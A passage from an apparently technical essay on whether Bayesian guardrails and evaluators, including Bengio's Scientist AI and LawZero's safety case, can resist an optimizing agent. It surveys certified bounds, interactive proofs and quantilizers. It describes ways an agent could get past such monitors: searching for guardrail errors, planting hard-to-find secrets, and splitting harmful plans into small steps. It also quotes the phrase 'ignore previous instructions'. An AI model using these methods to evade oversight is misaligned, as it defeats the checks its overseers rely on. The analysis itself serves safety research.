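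Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ at 5% requires α to be below about 0.00005. At that end of the range, the guardrail rejected almost everything. There is no guarantee when α is above about 0.001, so the intermediate settings probably had none.

In another test, the agent pulled arms at random with no guardrail. At larger values of α, the cautious estimate matched or exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but safer arms accounted for this result. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low, and an agent seeking high rewards would be drawn to the dangerous arms.

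With only 1,024 lists, a computer can calculate every posterior weight and check every plausible list. Bengio confirms in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the Bayesian calculations in these tests were exact, so the inference gap was zero and the agent had no approximation errors to exploit. The agent also didn't look for weaknesses in the guardrail. The experiment shows how caution trades off against reward when inference is exact, but it doesn't test whether an approximate guardrail can withstand an optimizer.

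### Searching for a dangerous theory

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. A modest sample of theories can give a good estimate of the average risk, but the highest risk may come from a theory that the sample misses. Finding a plausible theory that predicts harm resembles the MAP problem.

Bengio's essay explains that leaving a theory out of the set is dangerous because it can make the guardrail confidently wrong about harm, whereas wrongly including one only makes it too cautious.

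Samples from a network don't show which theories it has missed, so the essay suggests exploring more widely and ensuring that the network covers every theory in the scientific literature. The network would then miss only theories that people had missed too. This would help with general knowledge, such as which chemicals are toxic. However, the theory that matters may be about one particular option, for example that the secret behind an encrypted string triggers a failure, and no scientific paper would contain that theory.

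Critics commenting on *Bengio's alignment proposal towards a cautious scientist AI* also question whether the proposal's Bayesian part would work better than fine-tuning a language model to help identify harm. They argue that the proposal must still solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a person would say.

### More computing power

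*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops these ideas into a design called Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses amortized inference to answer questions based on those theories. The system is meant to have no goals of its own, and people could use it for research or as a guardrail for other AI systems. In the short term, the plan is to fine-tune existing language models as guardrails.

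Bengio argues that the full design would become more trustworthy with more computing power, whereas in most catastrophic scenarios AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. One suggested training method uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce each theory with a probability proportional to a given score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, the training loss reaches zero only when the network samples from the exact posterior. The training examples are synthetic, so the network can keep improving without more real data. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on specialized theories that much smaller networks can generate.

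The argument concerns a limit, and the hardness results suggest that approaching it can be very slow. Suppose finding an n-bit secret takes about 2ⁿ steps. A thousand times more computing power lets the evaluator find secrets about ten bits longer, but an optimizer can add ten bits with almost no extra computation. The 2025 paper requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, but that isn't enough here, because planting a secret is much easier than finding one.

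The agent's computing power may grow too. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in a million. If an agent can test ten million harmful actions against a copy of the guardrail, about ten will pass. If both then get a thousand times more computing power, and the guardrail's error rate falls to one in a billion, the agent can test ten billion harmful actions and about ten will still pass. The guardrail is a thousand times more accurate on harmful actions drawn at random, but no safer against this agent.

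Limited computing power also introduces a bias. For theories about the world at large, calculating the likelihood is itself an intractable inference problem, so the network has to estimate it. The paper says these estimates will tend to be too low for theories that require a lot of computation, which reduces their posterior weight, and gives this as a reason why scientists use chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. But an optimizer could benefit from harm that only such a theory predicts, because the guardrail would give that theory too little weight.

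The paper proposes several defenses:

- **Wider margins.** The guardrail estimates the error in its own probabilities and uses a stricter threshold when the error may be large. This helps with inaccurate weights, but an error estimate based on the theories the network has found may not reflect the ones it has missed.
- **More thinking at run time.** The guardrail generates explanations for a difficult query and corrects its estimate while the attack is happening. This gives it another chance to find a missing theory, but no guarantee.
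- **Rejecting improbable queries.** Conditional probabilities become unstable when the premise is almost impossible, so the guardrail can refuse such queries. But any detailed description is improbable, so a strict rule would also reject many honest ones.

According to the paper, more research is needed to find out whether such a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

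### LawZero's safety case

In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, published a formal safety case for Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a predictor that answers ordinary-language questions with estimates of the exact posterior. Its training data distinguishes "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true", and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much.

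The argument for accuracy depends on the predictor converging to the exact posterior on the queries it will receive. For a fixed distribution of queries, this means that the share with an error above a shrinking tolerance approaches zero as training continues. The paper notes that a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on rare queries. An agent that adapts to each new version of the predictor doesn't draw its queries from a fixed distribution, so the share of its queries that cause errors need not fall. The paper excludes adversarial queries and corrections for finite computing power from its scope.

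To allow for approximation error, Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins. If the limit on risk is 1% and the error is at most 0.4 percentage points, the guardrail should accept only estimates below 0.6%. But the bound on the error holds only for most queries, and an optimizer would search for the exceptions.

The safety argument addresses another danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. It groups all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

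P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is simple arithmetic, but it is harder to show that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training does not reward causing harm. They say experiments could refute a claim that R is small, but experiments alone could not confirm it.

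The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this calculation only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

An optimizer can provide the coordination even if the predictor has no hidden goals. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes 1% of harmful messages, and the chatbot can try 1,000 versions of each message before sending one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version of a given message passes is 99.996%, and the chance that all 10,000 messages get through is about 65%.

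The theorem would still hold in this case, but it might provide no protection. It defines a predictor as dangerous if its guarded use would raise the odds of harm above a set limit. If an agent searches for errors during that use, many predictors with ordinary, scattered errors could be dangerous in this sense, and R could be close to 1.

The paper's exclusion of adversarial queries matters because LawZero intends to use the system as a guardrail for other AI systems. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its research director Iulian Serban calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". A frontier system trained or prompted to get past the guardrail could send such queries. The announcement also says that the safety case alone doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built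 on the predictor.

The design may still resist some attacks. If a document contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the predictor treats them as something a person wrote, not as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to provide partial protection, but leave attacks on the system that labels the documents to future work.

A simpler result in an appendix shows that, as computing power grows without limit, the guarded predictor becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. This result still requires a separate assumption, because answers that are acceptable individually can be dangerous together. For example, if each answer can raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by just under 0.01 and these increases add up, 1,000 answers could multiply the odds by about 22,000. An agent could exploit this by splitting a harmful plan into small steps, even if there were no approximation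 error.

### Building the agent from the same predictor

Another possibility is to control how the agent is built. The 2025 paper suggests that stronger guarantees may require this, and proposes starting with an agent made from Scientist AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the same kind of mathematics could be used to train such an agent with similar guarantees. His 2024 essay had already proposed using one posterior both to choose actions and to reject unsafe ones, so that a theory missing from the guardrail would also be missing from the agent.

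This would prevent the agent from using knowledge that the guardrail lacks, but an agent can exploit an error without knowing about it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. If the generator learns which proposals the estimator accepts, it is an optimizer, even if both rely on the same theories. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects more broadly that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failure as an AI agent.

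Suppose the shared posterior omits a theory that predicts harm from one in 1,000 proposed actions. Among 10,000 proposals, about ten will look safe only because that theory is missing. If the harmful actions offer the highest rewards, as in the exploding bandit, an agent that ranks the proposals by reward will put those ten at the top.

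## Restricted models, certified bounds and proofs of a posterior

An evaluator that computed the exact posterior would have no inference gap for an agent to exploit. Exact inference is intractable in general, but an evaluator doesn't have to handle every model or accept every option. It can use only models in which exact inference is fast, accept an option only when it can bound the posterior tightly enough, or make whoever proposes the option prove what the posterior is.

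### Probabilistic circuits

Exact inference is fast on belief networks of low treewidth. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes probabilistic circuits as a wider family that includes these networks. A circuit is a graph whose leaves are usually distributions over single variables, and every other node either multiplies its inputs or takes a weighted sum of them. Given a value for every variable, the circuit outputs the probability of that combination.

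Inference on circuits is still intractable without further conditions, as *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) explains. The two most important conditions are:

- **Decomposability:** the inputs to a product node have no variables in common.
- **Smoothness:** the inputs to a sum node all have the same variables.

Take the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not-x₁ or x₃) again, with a fair coin for each variable. A circuit that multiplies one node for each clause is not decomposable, because both clauses contain x₁. This is the multiplication that gave the wrong answer of 9/16. A decomposable circuit can split on x₁ first:

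[x₁ true] × [x₂ either] × [x₃ true] + [x₁ false] × [x₂ true] × [x₃ either]

Each fixed variable contributes 1/2 and each "either" contributes 1, so the output is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which is the correct probability that the formula holds. To find the probability that the formula holds and x₃ is true, we change "x₃ either" to "x₃ true" and get 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Dividing this by 1/2 gives 3/4, the posterior probability that x₃ is true.

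The "either" leaves make the circuit smooth, which matters if we use the circuit to count solutions. If each leaf counts as 1 for a fixed variable and 2 for a free one, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, but it would be 2 without the "either" leaves.

If a circuit is smooth and decomposable, a sum over any set of its variables can be passed down to the leaves. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) notes that this takes time linear in the circuit's size if the leaves are easy to sum. Smoothness is easy to add to an existing circuit. Decomposability is much harder to enforce, according to *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017).

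Finding the most probable state requires a third condition, determinism, which means that at most one input to a sum node is above zero for any state. One can then replace each sum with a maximum. Without determinism, this can give the wrong state. Suppose a sum node has two inputs that each contribute 0.225 to the probability of state A, while one contributes 0.275 to B and the other contributes 0.275 to C. A is the most probable state, at 0.45, but taking the maximum would select B or C.

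The general MAP problem, in which some variables are summed out before the search, remains hard even under these three conditions. *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (2021) describes a stronger form of determinism that makes the problem tractable, but only for one chosen set of variables, and imposing this determinism on an arbitrary circuit is itself intractable.

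### What the restriction costs

If a fast method could convert every belief network into a decomposable circuit, exact inference would be fast on every network. So unless P = NP, some networks take too long to convert. A designer who needs fast inference has to replace such a network with a simpler model, which may replace computational error with error from misspecification.

The copied alarm shows how little this can achieve. Suppose a designer lowers a large network's treewidth by removing arcs, including the arc between the second alarm and the display that copies it. Exact inference in the new network then repeats the approximate evaluator's mistake and scores the option at +8.0. The inference gap is now zero, but the evaluator still accepts an option worth −9.0. The designer does at least have a list of the missing arcs and could refuse options that depend on them.

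The evaluator also has to restrict the payoffs. Suppose the model is n independent fair coins, and an option pays 1 if a logical formula over the coins is true. The option's expected value is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so scoring it is as hard as counting the solutions. If the payoff is a circuit, the evaluator can multiply it by the posterior circuit and sum the result. This is tractable when both circuits divide up their variables in the same way, a condition called structured decomposability. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) notes that circuits meeting this condition may need to be larger than those that don't to represent the same distribution.

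### Intervals that contain the posterior

An evaluator can keep a rich model if it computes an interval that provably contains the posterior and refuses any option that is not good for every value in that interval.

Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, built a tool called GuBPI that does this for models written as probabilistic programs. In its basic form, the method works as follows:

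1. Divide the range of each random draw into intervals.
2. Run the program on each combination of intervals. Interval arithmetic gives a range for the result and a range for the weight, which measures how well the run fits the evidence.
3. For a lower bound on an outcome, add up the combinations that are certain to produce it, using their smallest weights. For an upper bound, add up those that might produce it, using their largest weights.

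The tool also needs bounds on the probability of the evidence. If P(harm and evidence) is between a and b, and P(no harm and evidence) is between c and d, then

a / (a + d) ≤ P(harm | evidence) ≤ b / (b + c)

For the alarm, suppose the joint probability is bounded between 0.008 and 0.010 with a fault and between 0.045 and 0.055 without one. The posterior probability of a fault is then between 12.7% and 18.2%. Full load has an expected value between −10.0 and −4.0, so the evaluator can reject it with certainty. A gentler option that gains 10 without a fault and loses 50 with one has an expected value between −0.9 and +2.4. Its exact expected value is +0.8, but because the interval includes negative values, the evaluator has to refuse the option or use more computation to narrow the interval.

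An optimizer can widen the interval by making inference harder. If harm depends on a planted secret, the evaluator may be unable to rule out any probability of harm from 0 to 1, so it refuses the option. The optimizer can force refusals this way, but it can't get the evaluator to accept an option with a negative expected value under the model.

This assumes that the bounds are correct. Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with an earlier tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues on 18 queries, and the tools' bounds contradicted each other on several. For one query, the earlier tool bounded a probability between 55% and 56%, while GuBPI bounded it between 0.03% and 0.04%. A simulation with a million samples was consistent with GuBPI's bounds. An optimizer could exploit an error of that size even though the method behind the bounds is sound in theory.

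GuBPI has also exposed errors in samplers. In one test problem, a lost pedestrian starts somewhere within 3 km of home and takes random steps in either direction until they get home. Their step counter then shows a total of about 1.1 km walked, and the task is to infer the starting point. Importance sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, as implemented in two existing systems, gave clearly different answers. GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds that ruled out the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result, while a standard statistical check of the sampler was inconclusive after 32 hours. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) traces the error to an undocumented assumption that every run of a program makes the same number of random draws.

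The main limitation is scale, because the number of interval combinations grows exponentially with the number of draws, and programs with many branches have too many paths to analyze. GuBPI took 39 seconds on a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians and four hours on a two-dimensional version.

### Loops and unbounded payoffs

A program with a loop may run for any number of steps, so a tool can't list all its runs. Zaiser and colleagues' simpler method follows the loop for a fixed number of iterations, then allows for the remaining probability to fall on any outcome.

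Their example is a die thrown until it shows a six. Every throw is even, and the task is to infer the number of throws. After five throws, the finished runs that fit the evidence have a total probability of 0.2490, and the unfinished runs still consistent with it have 0.0041. The probability of the evidence is therefore between 0.2490 and 0.2531. Dividing the prior probability of a six on the first throw, 1/6, by these bounds gives a posterior probability between 65.9% and 66.9%. The exact answer is two thirds.

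This method can't bound the average number of throws, because the remaining 0.0041 could belong to runs of any length. For the same reason, an evaluator couldn't use it to bound the average loss from an option whose losses grow with the number of throws. Zaiser and colleagues' second method looks for a proof that the probability of long runs shrinks exponentially, which would also bound the average. The true average is 1.5, though most people guess 3. Such a proof doesn't exist for every program, and finding one can be slow. Both methods handle only discrete variables.

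### Approximate counts with certificates

A SAT solver can also provide bounds by counting solutions to within a chosen factor. The leading program, ApproxMC, adds random parity constraints until few enough solutions remain to list.

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the equation for the limit on solutions per round. The limit is about 72 for an estimate within a factor of 1.8, and about 227 for the factor of 1.3 that would settle the full-load decision. The extra precision is practical if the solver can handle the logical formula at all.

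The guarantee depends on complicated software, so Tan and colleagues made ApproxMC produce certificates. They first proved that the algorithm has the claimed accuracy, using a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs). For each run, a separate checker then checks the solutions the solver listed and the proofs that there weren't too many others. ApproxMC produced certificates for 1,202 of 1,896 test problems, and the checker confirmed 1,018 of them within the same time and memory limits. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting. They also found a bug in the SAT solver and a slight bias in the random bits, neither of which users had reported.

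The guarantee holds with a stated confidence, which was only 80% in these tests, so when an optimizer is involved, the evaluator has to allow for retries, as it does when it tests options on fresh draws. Raising the confidence takes fairly few extra rounds, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of error.

The guarantee also assumes that the random bits are independent of the formula, so the evaluator has to draw them after the option is fixed, as with posterior samples.

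### The sum-check protocol

A proposer wants its option accepted, and it often has more time and computing power than the evaluator. The evaluator can make the proposer do the exact inference and then check the result. Checking by listing every state would take too long, so the evaluator can use an interactive proof instead. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks a more powerful prover random questions, and a prover making a false claim will almost certainly fail.

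Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the sum-check protocol, which applies this idea to counting. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) explains that the protocol lets a verifier check, in polynomial time, the sum of a polynomial over exponentially many points.

The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not-x₁ or x₃) becomes

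g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) × (1 − x₁ + x₁x₃)

This equals 1 for each solution and 0 for every other assignment, so its sum over all eight assignments is the number of solutions. The prover claims that the sum is 4, and the protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover sums g over x₂ and x₃ only, and sends the result, s₁(x₁) = 2 + x₁ − x₁². The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 2 + 2 = 4.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x₁, say 5, and computes s₁(5) = −18. The prover sets x₁ to 5, sums over x₃, and sends s₂(x₂) = 12x₂ − 15. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = −15 − 3 = −18.
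3. The verifier picks 7 for x₂ and computes s₂(7) = 69. The prover sends s₃(x₃) = 92 − 115x₃, and the verifier checks that 92 − 23 = 69.
4. The verifier picks 2 for x₃ and computes s₃(2) = −138. It then works out g(5, 7, 2) directly from the formula and gets −23 × 6 = −138. The two agree, so it accepts.

A value of 5 for a true-or-false variable has no logical meaning, but the polynomial is still defined there, and this makes cheating difficult. Suppose the prover claims that there are five solutions. The correct s₁ would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 2 + 2x₁ − x₁². At 5 this gives −13 instead of −18, so the prover now has to defend another false claim. The two polynomials agree only at 0, so the prover's next claim would be true only if the verifier happened to pick 0. Otherwise the prover faces the same problem in the next round, and in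 the last step the verifier computes the correct value itself.

Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so with a prime near 2⁶¹, a prover making a false claim about this formula has less than a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of success.

For eight assignments, the protocol takes more work than counting. With 100 variables, direct counting would involve about 10³⁰ assignments, but the verifier would only need to check 100 short polynomials and evaluate the formula once.

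### Proving a posterior

A posterior is a ratio of two sums, so the prover can prove the value of each sum. To show that x₃ has a posterior probability of 3/4, it proves that the formula has 4 solutions and that 3 of them set x₃ to true. The same method works for belief networks with other probabilities when the polynomial includes the table entries. For the alarm, the two sums would be 90 and 585 out of 10,000. The evaluator then divides one sum by the other and scores the option.

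An optimizer that has planted a harmful secret gains nothing from this procedure. The exact probability of harm is 1, so the optimizer would have to prove a false sum to claim a lower probability. If it gives no proof, the evaluator refuses the option.

An honest proposer still has to do the exact computation, which is as hard as before, and do it in a form that lets it answer the verifier's questions. In the example with 100 variables, computing the first polynomial alone means summing over 2⁹⁹ assignments, unless the proposer has a better method than listing them. A harmless option can therefore be too complicated for anyone to prove harmless.

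### Proofs from model counters

Programs called model counters can count the solutions of some very large formulas exactly, and several now produce proofs that a computer can check without interaction. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, extend a system they first published in 2023. A program called D4 turns the formula into a decomposable and deterministic circuit, from which the count is easy to compute. A second program writes a proof that the circuit is equivalent to the formula, and a third checks the proof. The system also handles the weighted counts that inference in belief networks requires.

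Of 180 formulas from a 2022 competition, D4 finished 123 within 4,000 seconds, and Bryant and colleagues fully verified 111 of these. Producing and checking the proof typically took 12.5 times as long as running D4, and some proof files were larger than 150 gigabytes.

Bryant and colleagues also found a way to fool an earlier checking system, which let provers add any clause that kept a solvable formula solvable. For example, (x₁ or x₃) is true for six of the eight possible assignments to three variables. Adding (x₂ or not-x₃) leaves the formula solvable but reduces the count to four. If the formula described harm, a malicious prover could have lowered the calculated probability of harm from 75% to 50% and still passed the check.

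In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (October 2026) turned such proofs into theorems in the proof assistant Lean for 96 of the same 180 formulas. For those 96, the median times were 3.5 seconds for counting, 30.3 seconds for producing the proof and 15.7 seconds for the Lean run. They also found that the faster, unverified version of Bryant and colleagues' checker reported wrong counts on 7 of 91 proofs because of a bug that a one-line change fixed. An evaluator facing an optimizer should use a verified checker, even if it is slower.

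### Interactive proofs in practice

Non-interactive proofs can be enormous, and the evaluator has to read them. Interactive proofs keep the evaluator's work small, but for decades they were impractical because the standard prover listed every assignment. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) describes a prover built on binary decision diagrams, graphs that test one variable at a time and store repeated cases only once. The prover uses a protocol similar to sum-check, in which the polynomials correspond to steps that the diagram algorithm already performs. Answering the verifier took about 2.8 times as long as computing the diagrams.

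The table shows their results on the largest puzzles in one test set, compared with an older system that writes conventional proofs.

| | Interactive system | Conventional proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Solving and proving | 25 seconds | about 4,850 seconds |
| Data sent to the verifier | 132 MiB | about 7,470 MiB |
| Checking | about 1 second | 5,100 to 5,500 seconds |

The older system is slower partly because it is written in Python, a slow language. The interactive verifier also has a small chance of error, below one in a billion for these puzzles, and repeating the protocol reduces it further. The method works only when the decision diagrams stay small enough to compute.

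*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) still names the prover's running time as the main obstacle to using interactive proofs with SAT solvers. It describes a recent protocol that covers only one restricted type of proof and whose prover's running time is about n² times the length of a conventional proof, where n is the number of variables. Its own protocol covers a wider class and removes the factor of n², but needs two provers. Such protocols assume that the provers can't coordinate their answers, but one optimizer might control both. They also certify only that a formula has no solutions, which could show that an outcome is impossible but not that its probability is 1%.

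AI systems can also act as provers. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, gave ten models 100 true statements to prove to automatic verifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol proved about 21 of the 40 statements that required several rounds of interaction. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, proved 9 of the 40 unaided and 22 when given a description of how each problem was built and a strategy for solving it. Newer models may do better. Each failure would have made an evaluator refuse a sound option, but the verifiers had at most a 1 in 8 million chance of accepting a false statement.

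Even the strongest proof of a posterior covers only the inference, not whether the model is accurate. In the earlier example of humid and dry days, the model allows only one false-alarm rate, so a seller can correctly prove that the model gives a fault probability of 15.4% after any alarm. The option that gains 10 without a fault and loses 50 with one then scores +0.8, so the evaluator accepts it. If the seller offers this option only on dry days, the true fault probability is about 48%, and the option is worth about −18.6.

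## Guarantees against a limited optimizer

Certified bounds and proofs hold no matter how powerful the optimizer is, but the evaluator has to refuse every option whose posterior nobody can bound or prove. It can accept more options if it relies on a weaker guarantee, which holds only when the optimizer's search or computing power is limited.

*AISC team report*, from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, gives a reason to limit the search. An evaluator that maximizes expected value under an approximate belief is optimizing a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies. The evaluator could model the errors in that belief, but this second model would also be approximate, so it would have the same problem. The team therefore turned to soft optimization, which means choosing good options but not always the highest-scoring one.

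### Quantilizers

One soft optimizer is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a 2016 paper. It needs a trusted distribution of options. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, suggests using the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantilizer ranks these options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probability proportional to their weights.

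Let γ(x) be the trusted probability of option x, and P(x) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Let e(x) be the amount by which the evaluator overrates x, or zero if it doesn't overrate x. The quantilizer never picks options below the cutoff, and it multiplies the probabilities of those above it by 1/q. So for every option

P(x) ≤ γ(x) / q

and therefore

Σ P(x) e(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(x) e(x)

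The expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most the average overestimate divided by q. If the average is 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the bound is 0.01.

The proof does not depend on which options have the errors. The errors could all be in the top 1%, and they could be heavy-tailed or shared by every member of an ensemble. The quantilizer therefore turns an average-case guarantee into one that holds under limited selection.

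The evaluator that assessed 1,000 machines overrated full load by 11.4 on one of them, so its average overestimate is 0.0114. A maximizer always picks the machine with the error. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one of the top 100 machines at random, so it has a 1% chance of picking that machine and an expected overestimate of 0.114, exactly the bound. Otherwise it picks a machine on which full load scores −6.9, and the evaluator rejects it. The quantilizer must not then draw again, because redrawing until an option scores above zero would always select the machine with the error.

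### The price of a smaller q

A smaller q gives higher scores but a weaker guarantee. Suppose scores in the trusted distribution are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the average overestimate is 0.001. The guaranteed value is then the average score of the top fraction q minus 0.001/q.

| q | Average score | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.74 |
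| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | −6.04 |

The score rises slowly as q shrinks, while the possible error grows in proportion to 1/q. The best guarantee is about 2.7, at a q of about 0.003. If the average overestimate were ten times smaller, the best q would be about 0.0004 and the guaranteed value about 3.4. A more accurate evaluator can safely allow more optimization, which *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* describes as an appealing feature of quantilizers.

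A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers Taylor's optimality theorem the important part of the work. If we know only that the trusted distribution has a limited expected loss, no other method does better than quantilizing. A method that gave some option more than 1/q times its trusted probability would break the bound if all the error were on that option.

The same comment mentions a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to draw N options from the trusted distribution and take the one with the highest score. The chosen option's overestimate can't exceed the sum of all N overestimates, so on average it is at most N times the average overestimate. With 100 draws and an average overestimate of 0.0001, the limit is again 0.01.

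*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that quantilization and the KL penalty used in language-model training belong to the same family. The KL penalty restrains the average logarithm of the ratio P(x)/γ(x), while quantilization restrains the ratio's largest value over all options.

The difference matters for rare, enormous errors, which a KL penalty can fail to stop a policy from exploiting. Suppose an option has a trusted probability of one in a billion and a score that is 100,000 too high. It adds 0.0001 to the average overestimate under the trusted distribution. Now suppose a policy picks this option once in 1,000 times and otherwise follows the trusted distribution. Its KL divergence from that distribution is about 0.013 nats, but its expected overestimate is at least 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick the option at most once in 10 million times.

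### Options from outside the trusted distribution

The bound fails when the options come from a different distribution than the one used to measure the average overestimate. Suppose a purchasing department measures an average overestimate of 0.0001 on honest bids, but 1% of the new bids are fakes, each overrated by 1,000. The average overestimate of the new bids is then about 10, and if the fakes have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks a fake every time.

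Altered evidence causes the same problem, even if the options are ordinary. For example, a trained network's average error applies only to observations like those from its simulator.

Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. Suppose harm requires ten particular choices in a row, each with an independent probability of 1/2 under the trusted distribution. The probability of all ten is then 1 in 1,024. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at each step could make all ten every time, which multiplies the risk by 1,024 instead of 2. Quantilizing whole sequences restores the original bound, but the evaluator must then score complete plans before the quantilizer takes the first step. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each choice, quantilizing each choice separately is enough.

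MIRI reports that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Large overestimates and underestimates may cancel out under the trusted distribution, but the bound depends only on the overestimates. If their average is large, dividing it by q leaves almost no guarantee.

The bound covers a single high-stakes decision when its conditions hold. Suppose one trusted option in a billion causes a loss of a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10 million chance of picking such an option, so the expected loss is at most 0.1. The one-in-a-billion figure is hard to establish. Supporting it with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 billion draws, all of them harmless, and someone would have to know the true outcome of each.

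### Beliefs as market prices

Limiting the optimizer's computing power leads to a different kind of guarantee. The exact posterior follows mathematically from the model and the evidence, so an evaluator that can't compute it is uncertain about a logical fact. Standard probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

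Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced this requirement with one about betting. A classic argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Logical induction requires only that no efficient strategy can make unlimited money from the reasoner's beliefs while risking a limited amount. The setup has four parts:

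- Every logical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's belief, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.
- A theorem prover publishes more theorems each day.
- A trader is a program that produces a trading rule each day, based on the prices so far. It must produce the rule for day n in time polynomial in n, and its trades must change continuously with the prices.
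- A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how far its net worth can fall but none to how far it can rise. Its net worth counts each share at the value it would have under any assignment of true and false that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 and then gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

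A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose shares in two statements cost 20 and 30 cents, and the prover has shown that at least one of the statements is true. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. A market that kept offering those prices would be exploitable, even if nobody ever proved either statement.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any such theorem prover, a computer can generate prices that no efficient trader exploits. The algorithm works as follows:

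1. List every efficient trader, and let one more of them join the market each day.
2. Give each trader a budget so that its losses are limited, and combine them all into one large firm, in which traders further down the list have smaller shares.
3. Each day, examine the firm's trading rule and search for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

If any trader could exploit these prices, the firm would exploit them too, because its share of that trader's gains would grow without limit while the other traders' losses stayed bounded. Step 3 prevents the firm from doing so.

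Suitable prices exist because the trades vary continuously with price. For the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today", a trader that could buy below 50 cents and sell otherwise would profit at any price. But a continuous rule that buys at low prices and sells at high ones makes no trade at some price in between.

### An evaluator that outcomputes its opponents

The logical inductor sets its prices after examining every trader's rule for the day, and it runs far longer than any one trader. An evaluator facing a fraudster is usually in the reverse position. In the construction of Gutfreund and colleagues, for example, the optimizer uses more computing time than the algorithm it attacks.

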